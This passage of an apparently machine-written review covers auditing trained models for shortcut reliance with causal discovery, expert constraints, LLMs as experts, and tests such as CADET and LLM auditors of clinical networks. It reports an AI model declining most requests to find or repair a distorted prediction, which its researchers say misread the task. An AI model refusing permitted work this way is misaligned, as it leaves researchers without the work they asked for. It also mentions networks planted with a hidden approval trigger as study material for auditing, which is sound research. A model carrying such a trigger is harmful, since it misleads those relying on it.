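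Chowdhury, Rashid and Terejanu (2023), in *Evaluation of Induced Expert Knowledge in Causal Structure Learning by NOTEARS*, measured how much correct knowledge helps. They ran a version of NOTEARS on data from 160 random graphs with 10 or 20 variables. After each run, they picked one of its mistakes at random, imposed the correct answer as a constraint and ran it again. They counted how many edges they would have to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph. Their averages for 20-variable graphs correspond to about 1.4 fewer corrections for each edge they required and 0.6 fewer for each edge they ruled out.

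A required arrow helps more than a forbidden one because it settles the relationship between two variables. Ruling out A → B still leaves two possibilities, B → A and no edge. If the expert is wrong, this advantage disappears because both kinds of constraint exclude the true relationship.

The researchers had expected each correct statement to fix other mistakes too, but on average it fixed no more than the edge it described. In FCI, the orientation rules can spread knowledge further, as in the earlier example with tiers. But they also spread mistakes, as they did with the required edge from severity to scanner.

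### When some of the knowledge is false

In *Robust Causal Discovery under Imperfect Structural Constraints*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some of the expert's statements are false. Their random graphs had 20 variables and 40 arrows, and the algorithms were given only 40 cases. The simulated expert made 24 statements, half about arrows that existed and half about arrows that did not. The researchers then reversed 30% of the statements, marking real arrows as forbidden or nonexistent arrows as real.

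The RoaDs method checks the expert's statements against the data before using them. It treats every arrow the expert mentioned, even a forbidden one, as a candidate, and predicts each variable from its candidate causes. A candidate that contributes little to the prediction gets a low weight. RoaDs then looks for a graph that fits the data and agrees with the weighted statements. At each step, it looks for a change that improves both the fit and the agreement, and it stops when it can't improve one without making the other worse. This avoids fixing in advance how much the expert's knowledge should count.

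The table shows the average F1 score, which combines the share of reported edges that are true with the share of true edges found. A perfect score is 1.

| Use of the expert's statements | Linear, equal noise | Linear, unequal noise | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Imposed as hard constraints | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Added as a soft penalty | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
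| Checked against the data first (RoaDs) | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

In the linear setting with equal noise, the soft penalty did worse than ignoring the expert, even though *Continuous Structure Constraint Integration for Robust Causal Discovery* (2025), which introduced the method, describes it as adjusting flexibly to both accurate and false knowledge. In the nonlinear setting, the F1 scores overstate how well hard constraints and soft penalties did. Their graphs needed about 115 and 113 corrections on average, compared with 33 when the algorithm ignored the expert and 30 for RoaDs. Both methods had added far too many edges in order to satisfy the false statements and still fit the data.

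RoaDs can reliably reject a false arrow only under certain conditions, one of which is that the supposed cause must be independent of the effect once the true causes on the expert's list are held fixed. The rectangle in the shapes example fails this condition. If an expert wrongly listed the vertical bar and the rectangle as the causes of the output and left out the circle, the rectangle would help to predict the output because it carries information about the circle. RoaDs would give the rectangle some weight, so the data would seem to support the expert's mistake.

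Shan and Zhou (2026) propose estimating a separate level of trust for each claimed edge. A physical law deserves more trust than an edge suggested by a language model, and a single trust setting for all the expert's claims cannot reflect this difference.

### Why a penalty may not give way

An expert who is unsure could ask the algorithm to avoid an edge unless the data clearly support it. Methods like NOTEARS could do this by penalising the edge and relaxing the penalty if removing the edge makes the graph fit worse. Sundararaman, Girdhar and colleagues (2026) tested a natural version of this rule in *Guide, Not Bind* and found that it usually suppresses true edges.

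The problem is that the penalty starts shrinking the edge's weight immediately and grows throughout training, while the algorithm is still repeatedly checking how much worse the fit would be without the edge. Once the weight is close to zero, removing the edge makes almost no difference, whether or not the edge is real. The algorithm counts this as evidence against the edge and increases the penalty further.

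In one example, the true graph had a single arrow from variable 1 to variable 2, with a weight of 0.55, and the expert wrongly forbade it. Its learned weight fell to almost zero by the 14th of 40 rounds. Meanwhile, the unpenalized arrow from 2 to 1 grew to 0.5496. Letting the algorithm relax the penalty more readily did not help. At the most permissive setting, it relaxed the penalty in 24 rounds, but by then the reversed arrow already explained the data.

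The reversed arrow fits so well because the researchers judged the fit by correlations. If each variable has random noise with a variance of 1, an arrow with weight w gives a correlation of w/√(1 + w²) in either direction, which is 0.48 for a weight of 0.55. The variances would show the direction, because the effect has a larger variance than the cause (1.30 compared with 1), but converting the data to correlations discards this information.

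The researchers then tested the rule on 768 random graphs with 4 to 32 variables and 500 cases each. In every graph, the expert had forbidden one true arrow. They measured the fit in four ways, three of which keep the information about variances. An arrow counts as suppressed if its final weight is below 10% of the true value.

| Measure of fit | Suppressed, 4 variables | Suppressed, 32 variables | True arrow in final graph | Reversed arrow in final graph |
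|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 91% | 87% | 1% | 57% |
| Covariance | 46% | 66% | 20% | 42% |
| Least squares | 53% | 91% | 22% | 48% |
| Likelihood | 96% | 100% | 1% | 61% |

Likelihood can tell the two directions apart when all the noise has the same variance, yet it suppressed the true arrow most often, so being able to tell them apart is not enough to keep the true arrow. When the variances differed, least squares and likelihood tended to favour the wrong direction, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

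They also built an improved rule that briefly adjusts the forbidden edge to fit the data without the penalty before each check, so the check does not start from a weight the penalty has already shrunk. The rule also limits how fast and how far the penalty can grow. With covariance as the measure of fit, it raised the share of graphs with the true arrow from 20% to 25%, but the reversed arrow still appeared in 41%. The penalty applies to only one direction, so the algorithm can still fit the association with an arrow the other way.

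FCI avoids this problem because it doesn't use gradual penalties, but it applies constraints from the start and keeps them throughout. Sundararaman and colleagues recommend looking at the unconstrained solution before applying any penalty. An auditor using FCI can do something similar by running the search with and without each doubtful constraint. If the edges at Ŷ change, the verdict depends on that constraint, and the auditor should report this.

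### Using the expert only to order the tests

*From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) uses the expert's guess only to choose which edges the algorithm tests first, and never to overrule a test. If the tests were perfect, their order would not affect the result.

The order in which PC tests edges matters in small samples because PC chooses which variables to hold fixed from the current neighbours of the two it is testing. Suppose A and B are truly connected, and the graph also contains a false edge between A and C. While that false edge remains, PC may test A and B with C held fixed. Each extra test is another chance to miss the association between A and B and delete their edge. If PC removes the false edge first, it can skip those tests. Guess2Graph therefore starts with the edges that the expert believes are false.

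Of the two versions, PC-Guess keeps PC's usual routine, which starts with the tests that hold the fewest variables fixed. gPC-Guess runs every test for one edge before moving to the next, so it can remove a false edge early even if this requires holding several variables fixed. This order makes the expert more useful but gives up a safeguard, because PC's routine runs the more reliable tests first.

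Hiremath and colleagues prove two guarantees, both assuming no hidden common causes:

- With enough data and reliable tests, both versions find the correct edges, however bad the expert is.
- In a finite sample, expert guidance does not reduce gPC-Guess's chance of getting every edge right, on average, if the expert judges each edge correctly at least half the time. PC-Guess has this guarantee only for each stage of its search, not for the final result.

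The second guarantee is limited. It assumes that the expert's errors are independent and equally common for true and false edges. In a graph with few edges, an expert who rejected every possible edge would usually be right but would give the algorithm no useful order. The guarantee also compares gPC-Guess with the same algorithm guided by random guesses, not with ordinary PC. In simulations with 20 variables and 100 cases, gPC-Guess was the most accurate method only when the expert was right at least 70% of the time. With experts who were right less than half the time, its F1 score fell by about 8%.

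The method finds which variables share an edge but not the edge's direction. In an audit, the constraint on Ŷ would rule out one direction for each edge connected to Ŷ. But telling whether an edge reflects a cause or a hidden common cause would require extending the method to FCI, which Hiremath and colleagues have not done.

### Language models as the expert

Human experts may not have time to judge hundreds of pairs of variables, so researchers have tried using language models instead. An early study, *Causal Discovery with Language Models as Imperfect Experts* (Long, Piché and colleagues, 2023), assumed that the expert gets the direction of an edge wrong with the same probability ε for every edge. Its method looks for contradictions between the expert's answers and the set of Markov equivalent graphs that fit the data.

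In the earlier example of rain, wet roads and skidding, this set contains three graphs: a chain in either direction, or a wet road causing both. Suppose ε is 0.1 and all three graphs are equally likely at first. If the expert correctly says that rain wets the road and wet roads cause skidding, these answers have a likelihood of 0.81 under the correct chain, 0.01 under the reversed chain and 0.09 under the third graph. The correct graph then has a probability of 0.81/0.91, or 89%. If the expert instead says that rain and skidding both wet the road, at least one answer must be wrong, because the data have ruled out a collider. Each chain then has a probability of 47%. The method accepts the expert's directions only while the estimated risk of excluding the true graph stays below a limit set by the user.

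The method worked well for simulated experts whose errors followed the assumed pattern. Answers from two versions of GPT-3.5 brought the graphs closer to the truth overall, but the newer version was often overconfident, so the method underestimated the risk of excluding the true graph. On ALARM, a network about patient monitoring, the method excluded the true graph even when the user allowed little risk. Long and colleagues blame ambiguous variable descriptions, which would also make errors more common for some edges than for others, contrary to the assumption of a fixed ε. All these tests started from the correct set of equivalent graphs, so they did not include errors from estimating that set from data.

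Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, combined three small language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with three causal discovery algorithms. The language models estimated how likely each edge was and which way it pointed. They then averaged these estimates with the algorithms' results, weighting the two equally. On 26 published networks with 8 to 70 variables and 10,000 simulated cases each, the average F1 score was 0.57 for the language models, 0.66 for the algorithms and 0.76 for the combination.

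The language models found only 60% of the true edges, compared with 80% for the algorithms. But they got the direction right for 96% of the edges they found, compared with 77% for the algorithms. Of the language models' false edges, only 7% were true arrows in reverse, 31% linked variables whose connection ran through a third variable, and 30% linked variables with a common cause. The common-cause errors would be the most dangerous in an audit, because they resemble the false arrow from the rectangle to the output.

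A language model may also have memorised these published networks during training. To reduce this risk, the researchers renamed the variables. For example, in Asia, a well-known network about lung disease, the variable "asia" became "endemic_travel". They then asked another language model to rate how recognisable each disguised network was and how much its descriptions revealed about the causes. Neither rating was significantly correlated with the improvement from combining the two sources.

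This check is only weak evidence against memorisation. With 26 networks, a correlation would have to reach about 0.39 to be significant at the 0.05 level. The ratings also came from a language model in the same family as the one that wrote the disguises, which had seen the original networks. Kitson and Constantinou acknowledge that they cannot rule out recognition.

Memorisation would be less of a problem in a real audit, since nobody has published the model graph of a newly trained network. But for the same reason, a language model has no special knowledge of that graph. It can suggest how severity affects the choice of scanner, but it can't tell whether the network uses the scanner.

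### Ways to detect a wrong expert

The shuffling test by Eulig and colleagues, described in the previous section, can detect some expert errors but not others. If the expert wrongly forbids an edge, the graph usually implies a false independence, which the test can detect with a large enough sample. Wrongly requiring an edge usually removes an implied independence, leaving fewer to test. Reversing an arrow may leave the implied independences unchanged. For example, severity → scanner → Ŷ and severity ← scanner → Ŷ both imply only that severity is independent of the output given the scanner.

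The test also needs a large enough graph. There are six ways to assign the names in this three-variable chain, and two of them keep the scanner in the middle and so imply the same independence. Even if the graph is correct, a third of the shuffled versions fit just as well, so the result can never be significant.

Testing each edge directly can expose a false required edge. In the hospital that assigns scanners at random, a test would show no association between severity and scanner. Ankan and Textor's *Expert-in-the-loop causal discovery* (2025) describes a procedure based on such tests. Software uses independence tests to find pairs of variables where the current graph lacks an edge or has an unnecessary one. The expert then decides what to change and chooses the direction of any new edge, and the process repeats.

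This makes good use of what Kitson and Constantinou found, which is that data are better at finding edges and experts are better at giving them a direction. But the tests give little protection against an expert who chooses the wrong direction. They also don't help if the expert's options are too limited. In the shapes example, the software would correctly report that the rectangle and the output need an edge between them, but if the expert can only choose its direction, the result will again be R → Ŷ.

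### Is it safer to include too many edges?

An auditor may be unsure whether to include an edge between two features. Mazhar and Galhotra (2025), in *CAFÉ*, found that including too many edges was safer than including too few in a related problem, testing *machine unlearning*. Unlearning aims to remove the influence of certain information from a trained model. CAFÉ tests whether a feature still influences the model's predictions, directly or through other features.

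Mazhar and Galhotra give the example of a bank that must stop using applicants' precise location to predict whether they will repay a loan. Its model no longer takes location as an input, but it still uses commuting distance, which depends on location. CAFÉ works in three steps:

1. Change the applicant's location.
2. Update every feature that location affects, according to a causal graph supplied by the auditor.
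3. Check whether the model's prediction changes.

On two standard test networks, CAFÉ correctly identified which of two models retained more of the unwanted influence in 92% to 93% of comparisons. Existing checks did so in at most 71%.

When the graph contained extra edges, CAFÉ raised false alarms but did not miss real failures. In the loan example, income is associated with location only through a common cause, so CAFÉ should leave it unchanged. If the auditor wrongly declares that location affects income, CAFÉ will update income too. A model that legitimately uses income will then change its prediction, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that location still influences the prediction. If the auditor instead leaves out the edge from location to commuting distance, CAFÉ will keep the distance fixed, the prediction will stay the same, and the auditor will miss location's remaining influence.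 Extra edges could still hide a real failure if a false effect through income cancelled a real one through commuting distance.

This asymmetry does not hold for an audit with FCI. CAFÉ changes the model's inputs and observes the response, so the graph only determines which inputs to change. FCI has to infer the model's reliance from the graph, and an extra edge can change the marks on other edges. The false arrow from severity to scanner was one such edge, and it hid the network's reliance on the scanner.

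Extra edges are also risky in the world graph. Suppose the audit correctly finds that the network uses the scanner, but an expert has wrongly declared that the scanner affects the disease. The scanner then appears in both the model graph and the world graph, so the auditor will probably accept it as legitimate. If the expert instead omits a genuine link from the world graph, the auditor may investigate a legitimate feature unnecessarily. To avoid missing shortcuts, the auditor should therefore leave doubtful links to the disease out of the world graph.

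## Have such audits been checked against known answers?

The shapes simulation by Sani and colleagues was close to a test with a known answer. They wrote the equations that determined how the imaginary subject responded, so they knew which shapes affected those responses, but not which shapes affected the output of the network they trained on them. From the network's 81% accuracy, they could only "reasonably hope" that it followed the same rule. They could have checked by adding circles to some images and erasing them from others, but they report no such test.

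### What counts as a known answer

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two kinds of known answers for testing methods that explain models: the features that determine the label in the data, and the features that change the model's output. A shortcut audit needs the second kind, because its purpose is to catch models that have learned something other than the intended rule.

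The two answer keys can disagree because a model may ignore what researchers plant in its training data. *AttributionLab* (2023) makes this point about synthetic datasets in general. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example in which the importance of each feature in the function that generated the labels does not match the decision regions of a network trained on those labels.

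A model may also learn only part of a planted flaw. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks to predict who would die within a month. In one dataset, they cut the recorded odds of death about twentyfold for women farmers over 65, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded when families take dying patients home. The network's predicted odds for this group were only about five times too low.

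Models can also learn relationships that nobody built into the data. In another of Liu and Yang's datasets, the risk of death rose once a laboratory value passed a threshold. Networks trained on these data also learned interactions between that value and other laboratory values, although the equations had none. The same interactions appeared in three networks trained on different resamples of the same patients. An auditor who reported them would be describing the networks correctly, but a check against the equations would count the report as wrong.

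The direct way to learn how much a model relies on a feature is to change that feature and observe the model's output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on an earlier dataset of computer-drawn birds, in which researchers can remove a bird's wings and record how much the output changes. The program redraws the bird without wings, so the removal leaves no hole in the picture that might itself affect the model.

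One such change does not always reveal what a network relies on. If the network in the shapes simulation learned the best rule, it predicts a response whenever an image contains a vertical bar or a circle. Erasing the circle from an image with both shapes would not change the prediction, even though the network uses circles. Erasing it would change the prediction only in images without a vertical bar, so researchers have to try the change in many different cases.

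*PhysioTRACE* (2026) confirms shortcut reliance in this way for classifiers of brain recordings. An EEG measures voltages on the scalp relative to a reference, and software can recompute the same recording with another reference. Some classifiers were trained on data in which one reference was associated with abnormal recordings, while control classifiers were trained on data in which the reference was unrelated to the diagnosis. As the association weakened and then reversed in the test data, the first group performed steadily worse and the controls did not. Changing only a recording's reference could also flip the first group's predictions.

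The table ranks the options by how certain the answer is.

| Test model | Source of the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | Its author wrote the rule | It may not behave like a trained model |
| Trained model with a planted shortcut and confirmed reliance | Changing the shortcut changes the output | It may also use shortcuts that nobody planted |
| Trained model with a planted shortcut only | The data contain the shortcut | The model may ignore it |
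| Real model | None | Nobody can score the audit |

The correct answer is most certain for a hand-written program, but auditors rarely examine one in practice. For most purposes, a better test is a trained model that has been confirmed to rely on a planted shortcut, because it has the irregularities of real models and the correct answer for that shortcut is still known.

### CADET: a test with a hand-written driver

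The fullest check of an expert-based audit seems to be CADET, which Guo and colleagues, a team at the carmaker Geely, released in June 2026. CADET audits models that plan a car's path. It doesn't run causal discovery. Instead, it combines an expert theory of what can matter on the road with *ablation*, which means removing part of the input to see what changes. The audit has four steps:

1. Remove each object from the planner's input and measure how far the planned path moves. Divide this by the largest movement that any object in the scene causes, to get an *influence* between 0 and 1.
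2. Calculate how *plausible* it is that the object could matter. This is the larger of two numbers, one for how much the object overlaps the car's path and one for how soon the car would hit it. Multiply it by the detector's confidence and by a weight for the type of object, which is higher for pedestrians.
3. Calculate the score, influence × (1 − plausibility). A gate sets the score to zero if the plausibility is 0.6 or more, so that the audit never flags an object that could clearly matter.
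4. Flag every object with a score above 0.5.

To test the audit, Guo and colleagues built SpurGen, a set of 400 simulated scenes divided almost equally between sunshine, rain and night. They wrote the planner by hand to brake for vehicles and pedestrians in its path, with extra caution at night for pedestrians and in rain for vehicles that cut in. They also gave it two shortcuts, braking for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards only in sunshine.

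| Object | Number | Average influence | Average plausibility | Score from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in or entering the path | 402 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17 (0 after the gate) |
| Pedestrian | 153 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.13 (0 after the gate) |
| Tree | 851 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | 204 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Billboard | 171 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Only mailboxes combine high influence with low plausibility on average. Billboards look harmless in the table because their average includes rain and night, when they don't affect the planner. In sunshine, their influence would be about three times as high, high enough for the audit to flag them.

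The gate makes no difference at these settings. Influence cannot exceed 1, so an object with a plausibility of 0.6 scores at most 0.4 and would not be flagged anyway. The gate can matter in the full version of CADET, which raises the score of objects whose influence varies between environments. SpurGen doesn't provide the repeated measurements needed for this adjustment.

Guo and colleagues compared the combined score with three simpler methods. In the table, precision is the share of flagged objects that the planner uses as shortcuts, and recall is the share of the planner's shortcuts that the method flags.

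| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with the most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence alone | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Physics alone | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Invariance across conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Combined score | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

**Influence alone** flags every object that strongly affects the plan, including the car ahead. It finds nearly all the shortcuts, but two thirds of the objects it flags are real hazards.

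An audit that uses physics alone flags every object that could not matter, whether or not the planner reacts to it. Most of these are trees, which the planner ignores.

**Invariance** flags types of object whose influence changes with the weather or time of day, on the assumption that a real cause should have the same effect in all conditions. It catches the billboards, but it also flags pedestrians and vehicles that cut in, because the planner is sensibly more careful about them at night or in rain. It misses the mailboxes because the planner brakes for them in all conditions.

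The combined score mainly misses shortcuts that the planner uses only weakly and mailboxes near the edge of the lane, which have intermediate plausibility. It also sometimes wrongly flags a slow, distant vehicle that is about to cut in, because the vehicle does not yet look like a hazard.

The result depends on how strongly the planner relies on its shortcuts. Guo and colleagues repeated the test with three other hand-written planners. F1 was 0.96 for one that relied on its shortcuts more strongly, 0.75 for one that reacted mainly to real hazards, and 0.61 for one that relied on its shortcuts weakly. The last figure is low because, under the scoring rule, an object with less than half the influence of the strongest object in the scene can never score above 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raised F1 for the original planner from 0.92 to 0.94, and raising it to 0.7 reduced it to 0.81. A strict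 threshold makes a model look less reliant on shortcuts, as a strict alpha does in causal discovery.

### Noisy perception and a wrong theory

Guo and colleagues also added random errors to each object's position, speed and detection confidence. The combined score lost little accuracy even at the highest noise level, and they conclude that the physical theory is a stable basis for the audit.

Random perception errors move some objects closer to the car's path and others further away, and most stay on the right side of the threshold, but a wrong theory misjudges every object of a certain kind. For example, a child standing still at the kerb is outside the car's path and not approaching it, so both the overlap and the urgency are zero. The higher weight for pedestrians makes no difference, because it multiplies zero. If a planner slowed down for the child and for little else in the scene, CADET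 would flag this sensible caution as a shortcut.

The opposite mistake would hide real shortcuts. If the theory gave every mailbox a plausibility of 0.5, none could score above 0.5, and the audit would miss roughly four fifths of the shortcuts in SpurGen.

SpurGen cannot reveal such mistakes because the expert's theory is right by design. The planner's legitimate braking and the expert's plausibility score both depend on whether an object is in the car's path or about to enter it, but a real expert would not have seen the planner's rules.

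Another of their simulations gives some idea of what happens when the theory is wrong about some objects. Half of its 2,000 objects were spurious, and half of the spurious ones looked physically plausible. An audit using influence alone found 93% of these plausible-looking shortcuts. After the researchers added the physical theory, the audit found only 19%, and overall F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.67. Adding the adjustment for influence that varies between environments raised recall for these objects to 77% and overall F1 to 0.89. The adjustment helped because the researchers had made the influence of these shortcuts vary. The audit would have missed a plausible-looking shortcut that worked the same way in every environment.

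### Tests that share the audit's assumptions

Guo and colleagues also wanted to know whether hiding the flagged objects from the planner would make it more stable. For their first stability score, they removed irrelevant objects from each scene, choosing them by their low plausibility, and measured how little the plan changed. A score of 1 meant no change.

This test turned out to be circular. Suppose the auditor hides every object with a plausibility below 0.2 from the planner, and the test then removes those same objects. The planner could not see them anyway, so the plan stays the same and the score is a perfect 1.00, even if the theory of plausibility is wrong. Guo and colleagues got this score with all four planners.

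They therefore designed two other tests. One removes objects that are irrelevant according to the simulation's own records, and the other inserts an irrelevant object that did not appear in the audit.

| Objects hidden from the planner | Share of all objects | Chosen by plausibility | Chosen by the records | New object inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.822 |
| All implausible objects | 67% | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
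| Objects flagged by CADET | 13% | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.969 |

The circular test made little difference for CADET here, but it overstated the score by 0.064 for the planner with the strongest shortcuts. The table also shows that stability is a poor measure on its own. Hiding two thirds of the scene gives the highest score on every test, even though most of the hidden objects never affected the planner.

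A causal discovery audit is circular in the same way if an expert requires the graph to include certain arrows into the output and then judges the graph by whether it looks sensible. A test can also be circular if the language model supplying the expert knowledge has already seen the answers, which Kitson and Constantinou could not rule out.

### A real planner without an answer key

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a publicly available driving model, on 81 frames of real traffic with 4,016 detected objects. Removing an object that could physically matter changed the plan by 4.6% on average, compared with 0.5% for an object that could not. They calculate a ratio of 9.5 from the unrounded figures and conclude that the model mostly responds to the right things.

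They also report that the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average, about as much as a typical relevant one. They take this as evidence that the model sometimes relies heavily on shortcuts. But each frame had about 40 irrelevant objects, so this compares the largest of about 40 values with an average. Some of the difference between the largest value and the rest could be chance.

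CADET's influence measure adds to the problem because it always gives the most influential object in each frame a score of 1, even if removing that object barely moves the car. If the object is physically implausible, CADET flags it, so a planner that responds to almost nothing in a frame could still appear to use a shortcut.

Nobody knows which objects SparseDrive should have ignored, so these findings cannot be scored. The labels "relevant" and "irrelevant" come from the theory itself. Hiding the flagged objects increased the average distance from the human driver's path from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and the collision rate from 0% to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues argue that these standard measures cannot detect reliance on shortcuts. The small decline in performance could also mean that some of the flagged objects were useful. Stability rose from 0.887 to 0.896, but this was the circular version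 of the score, the only one available without known answers.

### Language models as auditors of clinical networks

Two studies from November 2026 checked what each trained network had learned before auditing it. Both used language models as auditors, and neither used causal discovery.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained small networks to screen radiotherapy requests for head-and-neck patients. A written protocol set four rules for when a request must go to a physicist. To plant a shortcut, the researchers arranged the training data so that a request broke one rule only when it also broke another. For example, every request with an impossible dose limit for the jaw also had an impossible cap on the highest dose. A network could then give the right answer in training without using the jaw limit.

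The researchers confirmed each flaw by testing the networks on requests that broke only the hidden rule. For three of the rules, the networks got at least 98% of them wrong. For the fourth, which concerned missing structures, they got only 54% to 68% wrong, so the networks had only partly learned that shortcut. The researchers also planted two other kinds of flaw, an outdated dose threshold and a hidden trigger that made the network approve certain requests it should have passed on.

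The auditor, the language model Claude Opus 5.5, received the protocol and the network's weights, but no data and no way to run code. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, including all 12 with a shortcut. However, it cleared only two of the five healthy networks without being forced to answer. It cleared a third tentatively when forced, raised a false alarm about the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth.

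The study also used a control that would be useful in any audit based on expert knowledge. The researchers gave the language model the protocol without the network's weights and asked it to guess the flaw. In all three attempts, it picked the jaw rule as most likely to fail, but it predicted that the network would be too strict, whereas the networks with that flaw were too lenient. Its correct diagnoses therefore needed information about the network itself. An audit by causal discovery could use the same control by asking the expert to guess the model's shortcuts before seeing the model's predictions.

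Healthy controls need checking as well. Three early networks that were supposed to be flawless made between 2,742 and 5,803 errors, and the researchers had to train new ones. Without healthy controls, an auditor that always reported a problem would look perfect. When Cajas and colleagues ran 12 shortcut detectors on synthetic data with no shortcut in them, three detectors reported one every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed the false alarms but also missed the weakest real shortcuts, which only five detectors reported. Their synthetic data include no predictions, so the test can't show whether a model relies on a shortcut.

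Before the audit, Liu and Yang also checked that each planted relationship had at least half of its intended strength in the trained network, and that control networks showed almost none. The main auditor, GPT-6 Astra, had to describe what each network computed.

Without tools, it found the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found a planted threshold in all three attempts but a planted interaction in only one of three. With a tool for running calculations, it found the planted relationship in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on control networks. It did just as well when the tool gave it only the network's predictions, not its weights.

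In all six attempts with the tool, GPT-6 Astra also found the group of women farmers whose deaths had gone unrecorded. On a network trained on correct labels, it raised one false alarm in six attempts. A short script that searched every combination of up to three yes-or-no features, with an optional age limit, found the group in less than a second, but put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. Liu and Yang note that the script had an advantage because they wrote it knowing what kind of group to look for.

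GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to find or repair a distorted prediction when given the standard instruction and no tools. One of its objections was that nobody can identify a distortion without a reference for what the prediction should be. Liu and Yang accept the mathematics but say this was not what they had asked. The objection has some merit for a shortcut audit, because the world graph exists to provide such a reference.

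These results are encouraging for auditors who can query a model. GPT-6 Astra could choose its own inputs and see how the network responded, whereas FCI has to work with the cases already on record. The networks also had at most 20 inputs, all already interpretable, so nobody had to decide which features of an image to record.

### Tests of causal discovery itself

Researchers do not seem to have published a test that first confirms what a set of trained models relies on and then checks whether constrained causal discovery gives the right answer. There appear to be none among computer science preprints, though a medical journal could have published one. The closest studies have known answers, but those answers are not about what a trained model relies on.

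Chen and Bhatia (2024), in *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, assume that the output causes none of the features and shares no hidden common cause with any of them. They prove that, if every combination of feature values can occur, a feature is a direct cause of the output exactly when the two remain dependent with all the other features held fixed. This test would catch the model that subtracts the effect of breakfast from a blood-sugar reading, because the test holds the reading fixed.

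With many features, testing each one while holding all the others fixed takes too much data. The faster algorithms therefore hold smaller sets fixed. They assume that a direct cause stays associated with the output whatever else is fixed, which is not true of the breakfast model.

Chen and Bhatia tested their algorithms on random networks of 100 variables, with 100,000 cases each. The basic algorithm's accuracy fell from 93% when the output had seven direct causes to 85% when it had ten. Three features of the test make it easier than a real audit:

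- The "models" were randomly generated probability tables. Nobody had trained them, so they had no shortcuts in the usual sense.
- Every feature that influenced the output was on the list. If an auditor left the circle out of the shapes example, this method would report the rectangle as a direct cause, just as PC did.
- When an algorithm reported too many causes, the researchers kept only as many as there really were, choosing those with the lowest p-values. An auditor would not know the right number.

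Takahashi, Shimizu and Tanaka (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery*, did use trained models. They generated 5,000 cases from a known graph with eight variables and trained a CatBoost model, which combines many decision trees. They then learned a graph from the data and used it to estimate how much changing each feature would change the prediction. The table shows how well the estimated ranking of the features matched the true one for linear data with normally distributed noise, where 1 is a perfect match.

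| Method | No constraint | Target causes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| LiNGAM | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| PC, most favourable directions | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| PC, least favourable directions | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Without any graph, the match was 0.56. The audit's basic constraint took LiNGAM from below that score to above it, which is some of the best evidence that the constraint is useful. But PC leaves some arrows without a direction, and the researchers used the true ranking to fill these in, once to get the best match and once to get the worst. When the relationships were nonlinear and the noise was normally distributed, no method scored above 0.39.

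Takahashi and colleagues seem to have calculated the true ranking from the graph that generated the data, not by changing the trained models' inputs. Their measure also includes indirect effects. In a simpler test where X affects Z and Z affects Y, X scored about 0.5, although a model could predict Y from Z alone. Such a model would not rely on X in the sense that matters for a shortcut audit.

Fairness research has the same gap. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) adds a known causal graph, hidden common causes and wrong labels to the UCI Adult data, because no real dataset about sensitive attributes comes with a verified graph. Researchers can then score the graph an algorithm infers about the world, but they still have no known answers about what a trained model relies on.

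A proper test would not be hard to set up. Researchers could train pairs of networks on the same X-rays, one with the scanner linked to the disease and one without, and confirm by intervention that only the first uses the scanner. They could then run FCI on the features and each network's predictions, first with correct constraints and then with some false ones.

Testers would have to decide beforehand how to count a "possible cause". If it counts as a detection, an algorithm that always draws scanner o→ Ŷ will detect every shortcut. Testing on pairs of networks, one that uses the scanner and one that does not, prevents this because the algorithm gets credit only if its output differs between the two.

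The number of networks matters more than the number of images. If FCI found the shortcut in all 29 of 29 networks, the researchers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of such shortcuts, but only in networks trained in the same way. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge this limit in their own results, since the three networks with each flaw differed only in their random starting point.

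## Would intervening on the model, or comparing environments, do better?

Scientists use causal discovery when they can't run an experiment, for example because it would mean giving people a disease. But an auditor can run a trained model thousands of times on any input without harming anyone. Inferring the model's reliance on a feature from old records therefore seems odd when the auditor could change that feature and look at the output.

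In the shapes example, intervening on the model could take far fewer images. With the circle missing from the feature list, FCI needed thousands of images to reliably detect even a hint of the omission. An auditor would still have to think of testing circles, but could then draw one on an image that has neither a circle nor a vertical bar. If the network has learned the best rule, its prediction would change, and that one image would show that it uses circles.

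### Setting the inputs directly

The objection is most convincing for models that take a table of named values, such as a bank's model for loan applications. The auditor can change one entry, keep the others and compare the outputs. This needs no independence test and no assumption about hidden common causes, because nothing outside the table can affect the output. It also detects reliance that independence tests can miss, as with the model that corrects a blood-sugar reading for breakfast.

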